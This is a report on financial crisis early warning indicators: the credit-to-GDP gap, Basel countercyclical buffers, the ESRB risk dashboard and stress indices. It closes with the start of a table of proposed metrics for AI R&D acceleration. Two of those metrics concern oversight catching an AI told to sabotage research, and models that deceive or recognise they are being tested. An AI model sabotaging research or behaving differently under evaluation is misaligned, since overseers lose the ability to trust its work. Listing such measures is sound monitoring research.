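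The methods and indicators also differed. Beutel and his co-authors left out neural networks because they took too long to compute in their set-up, while Bluwstein and her co-authors included them. The Bank of England study also used two kinds of indicator that the other lacked: credit growth in the rest of the world and the slope of the yield curve, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Adding these indicators, with the slope measured both domestically and worldwide, to an ordinary logit model that already included domestic credit raised its area under the ROC curve from 0.76 to 0.85 on the data used to fit it. Forecasters could therefore get some of the improvement from better indicators, without machine learning.

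The results also depend on how economists test the models. Many favourable results for machine learning come from cross-validation, in which the economist repeatedly hides part of the data, fits the model to the rest and predicts the hidden part. If the hidden part includes Denmark in 2006, but the model was fitted to data from Sweden in 2006 or Denmark in 2007, the test is much easier than a real forecast. Beutel and colleagues argue that cross-validation overstates the accuracy of complex models most. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bluwstein and colleagues also tested their models by forecasting forward in time and found that most of them still beat the logit.

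## How does the credit-to-GDP gap work, and can it be trusted when a decision is due?

The credit-to-GDP gap is the difference between a country's ratio of private credit to GDP and the long-run trend of that ratio. Since 2010, it has been the common starting point under international bank rules for setting the countercyclical capital buffer. It predicts banking crises about as well as any single indicator economists have tested, but it still gives the wrong reading in about 30 percent of quarters, so the rules leave the decision to people.

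### From a research paper to Basel III

Borio and Lowe, two economists working with the BIS, proposed the credit-to-GDP gap in 2002. Researchers had long believed that excessive credit growth leads to crises, but nobody had defined "excessive", as Drehmann and Yetman point out in *Which Credit Gap Is Better at Predicting Financial Crises?* (2021). Borio and Lowe compared each country's ratio of credit to GDP with that ratio's past trend. Dividing by GDP adjusts for the size of the economy, and subtracting the trend adjusts for the slow growth of borrowing as a financial system develops.

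After the 2008 crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, adopted the gap in its Basel III reforms. Its *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010) defines credit broadly, as all borrowing by households and non-financial companies, whether from banks, bond investors or foreign lenders. The definition is broad because a bank can suffer in a credit boom that other lenders caused, and because a narrower one would encourage lenders to move business to wherever regulators weren't counting. The guidance excludes government debt, which tends to fall in good times and rise in bad ones, and so would obscure swings in private credit.

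### How economists calculate the trend

The trend comes from the Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard method for drawing a smooth line through economic data. If c is the credit-to-GDP ratio in each quarter and μ is the trend, the filter finds the values of μ that minimize

Σ(cₜ − μₜ)² + λ × Σ[(μₜ₊₁ − μₜ) − (μₜ − μₜ₋₁)]²

The first sum grows when the trend strays from the data. The second grows when the slope of the trend changes from one quarter to the next. The weight λ (lambda) determines how much smoothness matters. If λ were zero, the trend would copy the data and the gap would always be zero. If λ were extremely large, the trend would be a straight line.

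Economists usually set λ at 1,600 when they study business cycles in quarterly data. Credit cycles last about four times as long, and a standard rule multiplies λ by the fourth power of that ratio. This gives 4⁴ × 1,600 = 409,600, which the Basel rules round to 400,000. At that value, bending the slope of the trend by 0.01 percentage points adds as much to the total as missing the data by 6.3 points in one quarter. The trend therefore moves slowly even during a strong boom.

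The filter normally uses the whole series, so the trend for 2005 would depend partly on data from 2010, which a regulator in 2005 couldn't have had. The Basel version is "one-sided", meaning that economists run the filter on data up to a given quarter, keep only the last point of the trend, and repeat the calculation when the next quarter's figures arrive. Most tests of the gap follow this rule but use today's revised figures for credit and GDP, so some hindsight remains.

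The trend also needs a long history of data. Borio and Lowe's rule of thumb is at least ten years, and even that may not be enough. BIS economists (2014) created 100 artificial credit series and calculated each gap twice, the second time leaving out the first five years. Ten years later the two versions typically differed by less than half a point, but a substantial minority still differed by up to 4 points. The differences were largest when the shorter series began near the top or bottom of a credit cycle.

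### From the gap to the buffer

The Basel formula converts the gap into a suggested buffer, expressed as a share of a bank's risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, with riskier ones counting for more).

| Gap | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points or less | 0% |
| Between 2 and 10 points | 2.5% × (gap − 2)/8 |
| 10 points or more | 2.5% |

For a gap of 6, the formula gives 2.5% × (6 − 2)/8 = 1.25%. A bank with $100 billion of risk-weighted assets would need an extra $1.25 billion of capital.

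The Basel Committee chose the thresholds of 2 and 10 by looking at past crises. The lower threshold had to be low enough for the gap to cross it two to three years before a crisis, but high enough that banks would need no extra capital in normal times. The upper one had to be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before major crises such as Japan's in the 1990s.

The committee's figures for the United Kingdom show how the formula would have worked. The committee dates the start of the UK crisis to the third quarter of 2007.

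| Quarter | Credit/GDP | Trend | Gap | Suggested buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 Q1 | 102.8% | 110.1% | −7.3 | 0% |
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4% | 122.6% | 2.8 | 0.25% |
| 2006 Q1 | 134.3% | 128.1% | 6.2 | 1.3% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7% | 130.7% | 10.0 | 2.5% |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3% | 136.3% | 14.0 | 2.5% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3% | 147.5% | 23.8 | 2.5% |

The gap crossed the lower threshold three years before the crisis, as the committee intended. The upper threshold left much less time. Banks have a year to comply, so a full buffer announced in the third quarter of 2006 might not have taken effect until the quarter when the crisis began.

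The last row shows the gap still rising in early 2009, mainly because credit was still growing, even though banks needed to use their capital to absorb losses. The formula alone would have kept the buffer at its maximum. Under the Basel rules, regulators should therefore use their own judgment to release the buffer promptly, and the release takes effect at once.

### How well does the gap predict crises?

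Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011), in *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, compared the gap with other possible guides for the buffer, using data from 36 countries. They chose thresholds and counted crises as caught the same way as the BIS study by Aldasoro and colleagues, so each indicator in the table had to catch at least two thirds of crises.

| Indicator | Crises caught | False alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
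|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 67% | 11% | 0.16 |
| Credit growth minus GDP growth | 69% | 16% | 0.23 |
| Property price growth | 68% | 20% | 0.30 |
| Credit growth | 67% | 22% | 0.33 |
| Money growth (M2) | 70% | 37% | 0.53 |
| GDP growth | 90% | 54% | 0.60 |
| Bank profits | 71% | 57% | 0.79 |

The gap's lead is clear but not completely secure, because the indicators cover different sets of crises. When Drehmann and colleagues used only the 18 crises with data on all the economic and banking indicators, money growth did almost as well as the gap, with a ratio of 0.16 against the gap's 0.15. They still prefer the gap because its result held up in both samples, while money growth did far worse in the larger one.

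The threshold for the gap in that table is 10 points, where the Basel buffer reaches its maximum. Lower thresholds catch more crises but give many more false alarms.

| Gap threshold | Crises caught | False alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 89% | 38% | 0.43 |
| 6 points | 75% | 21% | 0.28 |
| 10 points | 67% | 11% | 0.16 |
| 14 points | 42% | 5% | 0.13 |

At 2 points, where the buffer starts, the gap would give a false alarm in more than a third of calm quarters. The sloping formula makes these false alarms less harmful, because banks need very little extra capital when the gap is just above 2. A regulator who had to impose the whole buffer at a single threshold would face a much harder choice between early warnings and reliable ones.

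The gap also gives its warning at a useful time. The BIS economists compared six indicators in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012, using the area under the ROC curve. The gap performed best from five to two years before a crisis. Closer to the crisis, the debt service ratio did better.

Much of this favorable evidence comes from BIS economists, including Borio, and the tests include the crises that the Basel Committee used to choose its thresholds. But Borio and Lowe published the underlying idea about five years before the 2008 crisis, which made that crisis a fairer test than most indicators have had.

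The results of that test were mixed. In the Basel Committee's data, the gap averaged 11.6 points in the United States and 10.6 in the United Kingdom in 2007, up to the start of their crises. It averaged 17 in Australia, which had no banking crisis, and about −12 in Germany, where banks got into serious trouble through their exposure to other countries. The committee lists six such imported crises, and the gap averaged only 2.7 points in the year before them. Before nine very severe crises it averaged 17.1, or about 12.6 without Ireland, where it reached 53.

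### Would another filter do better?

The economist James Hamilton argued in 2018 that nobody should use the Hodrick–Prescott filter for any purpose. Among other faults, it can create cycles that aren't in the underlying data, and it behaves differently in the middle of a series than at the end, which is the part regulators need. He suggested instead predicting the current value of a series from its values several years earlier and treating the prediction error as the gap.

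Drehmann and Yetman accepted the criticism but tested whether it mattered for predicting crises. They used data covering 27 crises in 41 economies and calculated each gap from past data only. Their preferred version of Hamilton's method predicts today's credit-to-GDP ratio from its values 28 and 29 quarters earlier.

Hamilton's method did badly when its equation was estimated separately for each country. In the United States, for example, including the boom of the early 2000s in the data raised the equation's predictions of credit growth, so the boom no longer looked unusual. The method did slightly better than the Basel gap when one equation was estimated for all the countries together, with a different average level for each.

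| | Basel gap | Hamilton's method, all countries together |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Threshold | 6.0 | 14.9 |
| Hit rate | 66% | 66% |
| False alarm rate | 29% | 27% |

The difference in the area under the curve was not statistically significant. The better method would give one fewer wrong reading in ten years. Its advantage was larger after 2000 and in emerging economies, so the choice of filter could matter more in those cases.

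Both methods gave wrong readings for about three years in every ten, but only about a quarter of the Basel gap's warnings would be right, because crises are rare. In BIS samples, they come about once every 20 to 25 years, so roughly 12 to 15 percent of quarters are pre-crisis quarters. The one-quarter estimate combines that base rate with the gap's hit rate of 66 percent and false alarm rate of 29 percent.

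### A four-year change does nearly the same job

A much simpler calculation can also come very close to the Basel gap. In the Basel Committee's UK figures from the start of 2003 to mid-2009, the gap has a correlation of 0.98 with the plain change in the credit-to-GDP ratio over the previous 16 quarters. A good approximation for that period is

gap ≈ 0.76 × (change over 16 quarters) − 10

Between the third quarter of 2003 and the third quarter of 2007, the ratio rose 31.4 points, from 118.9 to 150.3 percent. The approximation gives a gap of 13.9, and the published gap was 14.0. The two are close because the one-sided trend adjusts slowly, so the gap mostly reflects how fast the ratio has risen in the past few years.

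This is one boom in one country, and the constants would differ elsewhere. But Drehmann and Yetman found something similar across their 41 economies using the change over 20 quarters. On average, that measure and the Basel gap each had an area under the curve within 0.04 of the best method's.

Officials can explain a plain change in the credit-to-GDP ratio in one sentence, and new data can't alter last year's value unless a statistical office revises the underlying figures. Because the gap is nearly equivalent to this change, it mainly measures how quickly borrowing has grown, and its trend is harder to interpret as the "right" amount of credit for an economy.

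### Do later revisions make the gap unreliable?

The most serious objection is that the gap for a given quarter can be revised after the decision has been made. *The unreliability of credit-to-GDP ratio gaps in real-time* (Edge and Meisenzahl, 2011) compares the US gap that a regulator would have calculated in each quarter since 1980 with the gap for the same quarter calculated from all the data up to 2010. The later calculation uses a two-sided filter, so its trend for each quarter also reflects data from the quarters that followed.

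With λ at 400,000, the standard deviation of the revisions was about three quarters that of the gap itself. The early and late versions had opposite signs in 27 percent of quarters. Edge and Meisenzahl then considered a regulator who imposed the buffer whenever the gap was in the top tenth of its readings so far. Only 40 percent of the readings that triggered the buffer were still in the top tenth in the final version. The regulator would have missed few quarters, since 91 percent of those that ended up in the top tenth had also triggered the buffer at the time.

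The main cause was the trend, which changed because each new quarter of data altered the filter's estimate of the trend's earlier values. The credit and GDP figures themselves changed little, whereas revised statistics were the main cause in the study of Latin American and European currency crises described earlier.

Several filters gave a false alarm at the end of 2001, just as a US recession was ending. Edge and Meisenzahl estimate that responding with a buffer of 2 percent would have reduced bank lending by between $45 billion and $141 billion. In the worst case, inflation-adjusted lending would have shrunk over the following year instead of staying flat. They expected only a small effect on interest rates.

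Economists at the BIS reply that the final version of the gap isn't a better guide to crises. They calculated it for their own sample, using later data that regulators couldn't have had at the time. It predicted crises better than the one-sided gap only when the crisis was less than a year away. At the horizons that matter for the buffer, the one-sided gap did much better. One plausible reason is that including data from the rest of a boom raises the estimated trend, which makes the early stages look normal.

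The American false alarms also look less clear-cut given what followed. According to the Basel Committee's figures, the one-sided US gap stayed above 6.9 points throughout the five years before the crisis of 2007, so the formula would have suggested a buffer of at least 1.5 percent for that whole period. Edge and Meisenzahl count the reading for the second quarter of 2003 as a false alarm because the final gap was not extreme. A regulator who had acted on it and kept the buffer in place would have entered the crisis with better-capitalized banks, but would have had to defend the policy for four years while nothing went wrong.

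The reply therefore answers the claim that revisions make the gap useless for prediction, but a decision is still hard to defend when the number behind it has changed. The economist Quast, who finds the Basel gaps still unreliable, warns that repeated revisions can damage a regulator's credibility and make the original decision hard to justify.

### Does the gap rise at the wrong time?

Repullo and Saurina objected in 2011 that the gap tends to rise when GDP growth falls, so a regulator who followed it could demand more capital from banks in a recession. For example, if credit is 150 percent of GDP and the gap is 2 points, the suggested buffer is zero. If GDP then falls by 4 percent while credit stays the same, the ratio rises to 156.25 percent. The trend barely moves, so the gap reaches about 8 points and the suggested buffer rises to almost 2 percent.

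The BIS economists looked for this pattern in 53 countries from 1980 to 2013. The correlation between the gap and GDP growth was negative but small. It came mostly from periods when the gap was too low to require a buffer, and from periods after crises, when regulators should already have released the buffer. In the remaining periods, the correlation was positive or indistinguishable from zero.

They also argue that the objection rests on a misunderstanding of the buffer's purpose, which is to protect banks from credit booms and busts. Credit cycles are longer than business cycles, and many recessions involve no banking crisis. In the recessions that Drehmann and his co-authors studied, inflation-adjusted credit was still growing more than half the time.

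These replies support using the gap to inform a sensible regulator's decision, but not as an automatic rule. Leaving out the years after a crisis assumes that someone has already overridden the formula. The Basel Committee accepts that the guide needs judgment, and says it may not be appropriate to follow it when the ratio has risen purely because GDP slowed or fell. One proposed fix is to divide credit by average GDP over five years. That could reduce false alarms in recessions, but the resulting gap predicts crises slightly less well overall.

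### How one boom can hide the next

A long boom eventually raises the trend, which stays high for years after borrowing falls back. A new boom can therefore begin well before the gap becomes positive. The United Kingdom had a banking crisis in 1990, after the gap had reached almost 20 points. In 1999 the trend was still above the actual ratio, and credit then rose from 103 to 120 percent of GDP by the end of 2003 without the gap rising above zero.

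Japan is a more extreme case. More than ten years after its crisis of the early 1990s, its gap averaged about −15 points. Credit could have grown by 17 percent of GDP relative to trend before the formula suggested any buffer.

The gap can also shrink while a boom continues, because the trend catches up. The BIS economists cite the Netherlands, where the gap signaled danger from 1998 to 2004 but the crisis came only in 2008. The Basel Committee's earlier figures instead show a Dutch gap of more than 8 points throughout the five years before the crisis. The committee used a narrower measure of Dutch credit, which may explain the discrepancy. If so, a regulator could have reached opposite conclusions about the same boom depending on which loans the statistics included.

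No way of recalculating the trend fully solves this problem, because credit that stays high for a long time might be either a sustainable change or a danger that hasn't yet materialized. The BIS economists recommend looking at other indicators in such cases.

### Weaker results in emerging economies

The early evidence for the gap came mostly from rich countries. When the BIS economists tested it on emerging economies, it did better than chance but not as well as in advanced ones, and it was barely informative more than three years before a crisis. They had at most ten crises in emerging economies, too few to measure the gap's performance precisely. Drehmann and Yetman also found lower scores and much wider margins of error for emerging economies.

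Short and broken data series also make the gap less reliable. Indonesia's credit-to-GDP ratio rose by 50 percentage points in the Asian crisis because the currency's collapse made foreign loans far larger in local currency. Widespread defaults followed. A simulation suggests that this jump and the subsequent fall in the ratio would distort the gap for about ten years.

As a financial system grows and more households and businesses gain access to loans, credit can expand quickly for good reasons. The trend absorbs this expansion if the pace is steady, but if it speeds up, the gap rises just as it would in a dangerous boom. Raising the buffer in response could slow useful development.

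The Basel thresholds also mean different things in different countries, because they are fixed numbers of percentage points. Credit has to be only 1.3 percent above trend to reach the lower threshold in a country where the trend is 150 percent of GDP, but almost 7 percent above it where the trend is 30 percent. The Basel Committee looked for a relationship between countries' income and the typical level of the gap but found none, so it kept the same thresholds for every country.

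### What did regulators do with it?

Under the Basel rules, national authorities should calculate the suggested buffer, publish it regularly and take it into account. They don't have to give it a dominant role, but they must explain what information they used. The euro area's central bank, the ECB (2019), calls this approach "guided discretion".

Authorities soon began using other indicators alongside the gap. By 2014 the Bank of England had a list of 18, including the gap, and the central banks of Switzerland, Norway and India also monitored several others. Many of the added indicators measured property market conditions. South Africa's central bank argued that the gap was not appropriate for its country at the time.

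Such arguments are sometimes right, but they are hard to test. Most countries have had no more than two banking crises in the period covered by the data, so a regulator can't show from its own country's history alone that the gap works or fails there. The BIS economists warn against rejecting the gap because of one wrong signal, and suggest exceptions should be rare. Discretion lets officials ignore a rise in the gap that comes only from a recession, but it also lets them put off an unpopular increase in capital requirements during a boom, when the case for acting is strongest.

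Later rules also made the buffer more targeted. The BIS's consolidated Basel guidelines include a buffer for lending to one sector, such as home loans. A regulator worried about a housing boom can therefore require extra capital against mortgages without raising the cost of lending to every business.

When the pandemic struck in 2020, few countries had built up a buffer they could release, and even those buffers could be small. Lithuania's rate in the ECB's 2019 overview was 0.5 percent, a fifth of the Basel formula's maximum. A credit indicator also can't predict a pandemic, so following the gap more closely would have helped only countries that happened to be in a credit boom at the time.

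Many regulators have since moved towards the practice Döme and Sigmund found in Europe, a positive neutral buffer that stays above zero even when credit looks normal. This avoids two of the gap's main weaknesses, because banks already hold the capital when a shock arrives without warning, and regulators don't have to identify a boom a year or more before it ends. Regulators can still raise the buffer if the gap and other indicators point to danger.

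A permanent buffer means banks hold extra capital in years when they turn out not to need it, but the economic cost may be modest. The BIS economists cite studies whose median estimates suggest that raising capital requirements by 1 percentage point reduces GDP by 0.1 to 0.2 percent, while the long-run effect of better-capitalized banks is positive. If those estimates are right, the buffer costs little compared with a crisis, which costs a rich country about a third of a year's output.

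## Why does the ESRB say its risk dashboard is not an early warning system?

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) publishes a dashboard of charts on the EU's financial system every quarter. On the first page of the June 2026 issue, the ESRB (2026) calls it "not an early-warning system" and tells readers not to draw mechanical conclusions from it. The disclaimer is accurate because the dashboard doesn't define a crisis, set a signal window or include a rule for turning its figures into an alarm. A board of central bankers and regulators decides when to warn, and it can act on risks that don't appear in any of the charts.

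### What the ESRB can do

The EU set up the ESRB in Frankfurt after the 2008 crisis. Its founding law, *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), tasks it with collecting information, ranking risks to the whole financial system, issuing warnings and recommending remedies. The law also requires it to develop the dashboard with the EU's banking, insurance and securities regulators. The ESRB has no power to raise banks' capital requirements or limit mortgage lending, since those decisions belong mostly to national authorities.

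The ESRB's General Board decides on warnings and recommendations. It has 37 voting members: the ECB's president and vice-president, 27 national representatives (usually central bank governors), the heads of the three EU regulators, one member from the European Commission and four from the ESRB's advisory committees. The ECB president chairs it. No member may work in the financial industry or hold a post in a national government, so ministers have no vote.

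### 71 indicators without a common threshold

The June 2026 dashboard has 71 numbered indicators in eight categories.

| Category | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Links within the financial system and composite measures | 10 | Composite indicator of systemic stress |
| Macroeconomic risk | 11 | Credit-to-GDP gap |
| Credit risk | 14 | Over- or undervaluation of homes |
| Funding and liquidity | 9 | Banks' loans relative to deposits |
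| Market risk | 6 | Share prices relative to earnings |
| Profitability and solvency | 5 | Banks' return on equity |
| Structural risk | 7 | Size of the banking sector relative to GDP |
| Central counterparties (firms that guarantee trades between others) | 9 | Resources to cover a member's default |

Some of the dashboard's indicators have a record as early warning indicators, including the credit-to-GDP gap, which the ESRB calculates with the same slow-moving trend as the Basel buffer guide. Others measure different things. The cost of insuring government debt against default reflects what investors fear today, and the size of the banking sector is a better guide to how much damage a crisis could do than to when one might come. An official who counted the alarming charts would be combining these different kinds of information into one total.

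The number of indicators is also a problem. If the ESRB gave each of the 71 a threshold that it crosses in 10 percent of quarters, the strictest level Edison allowed in her search, an average of about seven would be signaling at any time. Many of the charts also show EU countries separately, which would multiply the signals. The charts for government debt and deficits do have lines at 60 and 3 percent of GDP, but those are the limits in the EU's budget rules and are not based on the record of past crises.

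Economists could build a warning model from data like these. Macrosynergy's *Signaling systemic risk* describes an ECB proposal to choose one measure for each kind of vulnerability based on its early warning record, put the measures on a common scale and add them up. The ESRB's disclaimer therefore reflects the dashboard's intended purpose and doesn't show that the data are useless for prediction.

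### How the composite indicator of systemic stress works

The first chart in the dashboard comes closest to a single reading for the whole financial system. The ESRB (2026) explains in its methods annex how the ECB calculates it.

The calculation starts with 15 measures of stress, mostly from market prices. Three measures cover each of five parts of the system: banks and other financial intermediaries, money markets, shares, bonds, and foreign exchange.

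The ECB replaces each reading with its rank among past readings of the same measure. A reading higher than 90 percent of past readings becomes 0.9, whether it was measured in percentage points or euros. The ECB then averages the three results for each part of the system. If the three bond measures stand at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the bond market scores 0.8.

The last step borrows from portfolio theory, the mathematics of how risky a group of investments is. Investments that tend to fall together make a portfolio riskier. In the same way, the indicator treats stress as more serious when it hits several markets together. With equal weights for the five markets, a simplified version is

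indicator = (1/25) × Σᵢ Σⱼ ρᵢⱼ × sᵢ × sⱼ

Each s is the score of one market, and ρ is the recent correlation between two of them (1 for a market paired with itself). The sum runs over all 25 pairings. If all five markets score 0.8, the result depends only on their correlations.

| Correlation between each pair of markets | Indicator |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.64 |

The result always lies between 0 and 1. Using ranks makes very different measures comparable, but it discards information about size. A record reading scores about the same whether it narrowly beats the old record or doubles it, so the indicator doesn't show well how much worse a new crisis is than earlier ones.

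*CISS*, by Kremer, Lo Duca and Holló, describes its indicator as a measure of "contemporaneous stress". Market prices swing and borrowing costs jump once investors are already worried, so measures based on them are usually low in a boom, when an official would most want a warning. The ESRB's annual report for 2025 has a recent example. Expected volatility in share prices stayed fairly low for most of 2025, apart from a spike in April, yet the ESRB rated the risk of a disorderly fall in markets as severe.

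The economist Danielsson, in *The ECB Systemic Risk Indicator*, calls the indicator "systematically wrong", too low before a crisis and too high after it. He points out that it peaked in December 2008, when the crisis was already obvious, and that in August 2017 it stood at 0.0518, close to its lowest ever. He is right that a low reading is no evidence of safety, but a measure of current stress should have been high in December 2008.

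Danielsson also worries that regulators might use the indicator to decide when to release the countercyclical buffer, and so let banks' capital fall just when it should rise. This is partly an objection to the buffer itself, whose purpose is to give banks capital they can use in a crisis. A stress indicator can help regulators time the release, which the credit-to-GDP gap does badly, though it would not have helped them build up the buffer in 2005. Chavleishvili and Kremer (2025) propose a new stress indicator in *CISS of death*, but acknowledge that economists still don't agree on how to measure overall financial distress.

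### From the charts to a warning

The General Board meets at least four times a year. The ESRB produced the June 2026 dashboard on June 12, the board met on June 25, and the dashboard was published on July 2. Staff and advisory committees bring the board other evidence, such as stress tests and reports on particular markets.

In its assessment, the board marks a systemic risk yellow, an elevated one orange and a severe one red. In March 2026 it marked a disorderly market correction red. The board assigns these colors by judgment, whereas the similar red and amber zones that BIS economists set for debt service come from fixed thresholds.

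A color obliges nobody to act. If the board wants to go further, European Union law gives it two instruments.

| | Warning | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Describes a significant risk | Asks for specific action by a deadline |
| Vote needed | Simple majority | Two thirds of votes cast |
| Vote needed to publish it | Two thirds of votes cast | Two thirds of votes cast |
| Duty on the recipient | None to act or explain | Act or explain why not |

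Before publishing a warning or recommendation, the ESRB must tell the Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, early enough for it to react. Recipients must keep unpublished warnings confidential. Outsiders may not know about all of the ESRB's warnings, so they can't calculate what share came true.

Breaching the duty to act or explain carries no fine. A government or regulator that receives a recommendation must report what it did, or justify doing nothing, to the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission. If the ESRB finds the explanation inadequate, it informs the Parliament and the Council. When the recommendation is public, the Parliament can also invite the ESRB's chair to discuss it.

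Experts from the ESRB's own member institutions assess the replies. Between April 2025 and March 2026 they completed three assessments, covering two recommendations, and judged most recipients fully or largely compliant. For one recommendation, they found that many recipients had sufficiently explained their inaction. These grades show whether officials responded to a recommendation, not whether the ESRB was right about the risk. They can also take years. The ESRB planned its first assessment of a 2022 recommendation on commercial property for 2026.

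### What happened after the housing warnings?

The ESRB has issued its longest series of warnings about housing. By July 2025, it had issued 18 warnings to individual countries, along with eight recommendations, in three rounds.

| Published | Warnings | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden, United Kingdom | None |
| September 2019 | Czech Republic, France, Germany, Iceland, Norway | Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Sweden |
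| February 2022 | Bulgaria, Croatia, Hungary, Liechtenstein, Slovakia | Austria, Germany |

The main concerns were high household debt and house prices that were rising fast or already looked too high. The eight countries that received warnings in 2016 had no duty to respond. Three years later, the ESRB thought the problem was still serious enough in six of them to need a recommendation.

Austria took longer. The ESRB warned it in 2016 and recommended legally binding limits on mortgages in 2022. Austria introduced them that June, more than five years after the warning. They capped a mortgage at 90 percent of the home's value, repayments at 40 percent of the borrower's income and the length of the loan at 35 years. In July 2025 Austria kept the same limits but made them non-binding.

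Several other countries on the list, including the Czech Republic, Hungary and Iceland, also limited how much people could borrow to buy a home. Some required banks to hold more capital. Germany, which the ESRB warned in 2019, adopted an extra capital requirement of 2 percent on loans secured by homes in 2022, and halved it in May 2025 after the market stabilized. Belgium decided to end its 6 percent mortgage buffer from July 2026 and rely on a higher general buffer. Sweden has extended a rule that stops banks from treating mortgages as almost riskless when they calculate how much capital they need.

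It is hard to know how much of this the ESRB caused. National authorities had their own reasons to worry about housing, and Sweden had its rule before it received the 2019 recommendation. But the pattern is consistent with warnings that took years to have some influence.

The predictions are just as hard to grade. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, and house prices then fell in several of the countries on the list, including Germany and Sweden, but none of the 18 countries had a systemic banking crisis. If the warnings are treated as predictions of a banking crisis within three years, every one would count as a false alarm. If they are treated as predictions of a fall in house prices, some of the later warnings would be correct, but the 2016 warning to Sweden would still have come more than five years early. Stricter lending rules and extra capital might also have prevented a crisis. The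 ESRB was warning about "medium-term" vulnerabilities, which can exist even if no crisis follows, so it is difficult to say what would have proved it wrong.

### The general warning of September 2022

In September 2022 the ESRB issued its first general warning about the whole EU financial system. Energy prices had risen sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine, and central banks were raising interest rates. The ESRB thought a weaker economy, falling asset prices and loan losses had become more likely to occur together. It asked financial firms and authorities to prepare for severe scenarios and to preserve or increase their capacity to absorb losses.

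Serious trouble came quickly, though mostly outside the EU. The day before the ESRB published the warning, the Bank of England had to buy government bonds because pension funds were being forced to sell them. Credit Suisse failed the following March. EU banks avoided a systemic crisis.

Between the third quarter of 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, the capital that euro area banks held in countercyclical buffers grew by €82.4 billion. By March 2026, 25 countries in the European Economic Area had a buffer above zero in force or announced. The ESRB wanted this kind of response, but many regulators were already moving towards a permanent buffer, so the increase can't all be attributed to the warning.

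The four-outcome table can't be used to judge whether this warning was a success. The ESRB was describing a tail risk, an unlikely event that would do great damage. If the chance of a crisis had risen from 2 to 10 percent, a warning would have been sensible even though no crisis would have followed nine times out of ten. Judging such warnings fairly would require many of them, each with a stated probability, and the ESRB had issued only one.

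### The IMF's private warnings to ministers

The ESRB covers the EU. According to a text of the law from the Council of the European Union, its founders expected global warnings to come from the IMF and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which monitors the world financial system for the G20 countries. In late 2008, G20 finance ministers had asked both organizations to develop an Early Warning Exercise. In *Forewarned Is Forearmed*, Lipsky (2010), then a senior IMF official, explains that there were danger signs before the crisis, but nobody had combined them into a warning that policymakers could act on.

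Despite its name, the IMF's Early Warning Exercise did not try to predict when a crisis would happen. Staff looked for tail risks, which were separate from the main risks to the IMF's ordinary economic forecast, using several models and advice from policymakers, academics and people working in financial markets. Each warning was supposed to contain a plausible scenario, the consequences of doing nothing and specific policy advice.

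The IMF presented the results to a committee of finance ministers and central bank governors, and its staff raised the relevant parts with individual governments. The warning therefore reached finance ministers, who have the power to act but no seat on the ESRB's General Board. But the IMF kept the content confidential so that officials could speak frankly and nobody would mistake a worst case for its forecast. Outsiders could check even less of the IMF's exercise than of the ESRB's work, because the ESRB publishes its indicators and some of its warnings.

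### Would a fixed rule do better?

A board can respond to a danger that has no tested indicator. In the ESRB's *Outcomes of the 62nd General Board meeting* (2026), the board concluded that economic and market risks had eased since March but that cyber risk had become severe, partly because the abilities of the newest AI models had structurally increased cyber risk to the financial system. None of the dashboard's 71 indicators measures cyber risk, so a rule based on them could not have detected that increase.

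Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*, reports that the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, gave G20 ministers a similar message at the end of August, ranking cyber risk from advanced AI above every other immediate threat to global finance. This agreement makes the ESRB's judgment look less unusual, but it is weaker evidence than two independent forecasts would be, because both bodies were reacting to the same AI systems.

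Relying on judgment also avoids giving a weak model too much authority. Two versions of the signals method, applied to the same month in 1996, put Thailand's risk of a currency crisis at about 16 and 32 percent. A trigger set at 25 percent would have fired under one version but not the other. People who see both figures can at least recognize how uncertain the estimate is.

Relying on judgment has drawbacks. In housing, years passed between a warning and binding action, partly because of national politics, and a numerical trigger without legal force might have done no better. But the ESRB's procedure is also an obstacle. A recommendation needs two thirds of the votes, and many voters run national institutions that may receive it. They have expert knowledge of the risks but also a reason to avoid criticism of their own policies.

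The other drawback is that a board's warnings can be too vague to be proven wrong. In its annual report, the ESRB warned of a "sharp and disorderly market correction" over a three-year risk horizon. It also described a fall in the prices of risky assets in early 2026 as "orderly". Another observer might have called the same fall disorderly and counted the warning as correct.

The General Board could reduce this problem without giving up its discretion. Each time its members rated the risk, they could write down the probability of a precisely defined event, such as a 30 percent fall in European share prices within a year. IMF staff have recorded their crisis models' forecasts in advance since 1999, which is how economists learned that some of those models performed poorly. After 40 or 50 quarterly meetings, the ESRB would know whether the events its members considered likely had happened more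 often than those they considered unlikely.

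## Which measures of AI acceleration could serve as indicators?

Economists building a warning model want indicators with a long history, a fixed definition, regular publication and small revisions. It also helps if the people reporting an indicator have no stake in it, and if it changes early enough for someone to act. No measure of AI acceleration available in late 2026 meets all these conditions. The most detailed figures come from one company, Anthropic, and they suggest very different speedups in its research.

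### Fourteen proposed metrics

In March 2026 Chan and colleagues proposed 14 metrics in four groups. Experimental metrics come from tests on AI systems, survey metrics from questions to staff, operational metrics from monitoring research as it happens, and organizational metrics from records of staff, spending and rules.

| Group | Metric | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental | 1. AI performance on AI R&D tasks | Real research is longer and less clearly defined |
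| Experimental | 2. AI compared with humans and mixed teams | Results depend on the skill of the humans |
| Experimental | 3. How often oversight catches an AI told to sabotage research | Doesn't show whether AI would try this unprompted |
| Experimental | 4. Tests for deception, sabotage and similar behavior | Models may recognize that they are in a test |
| Experimental | 5. Fall in the computing power needed for a given score | Has many causes besides automation |
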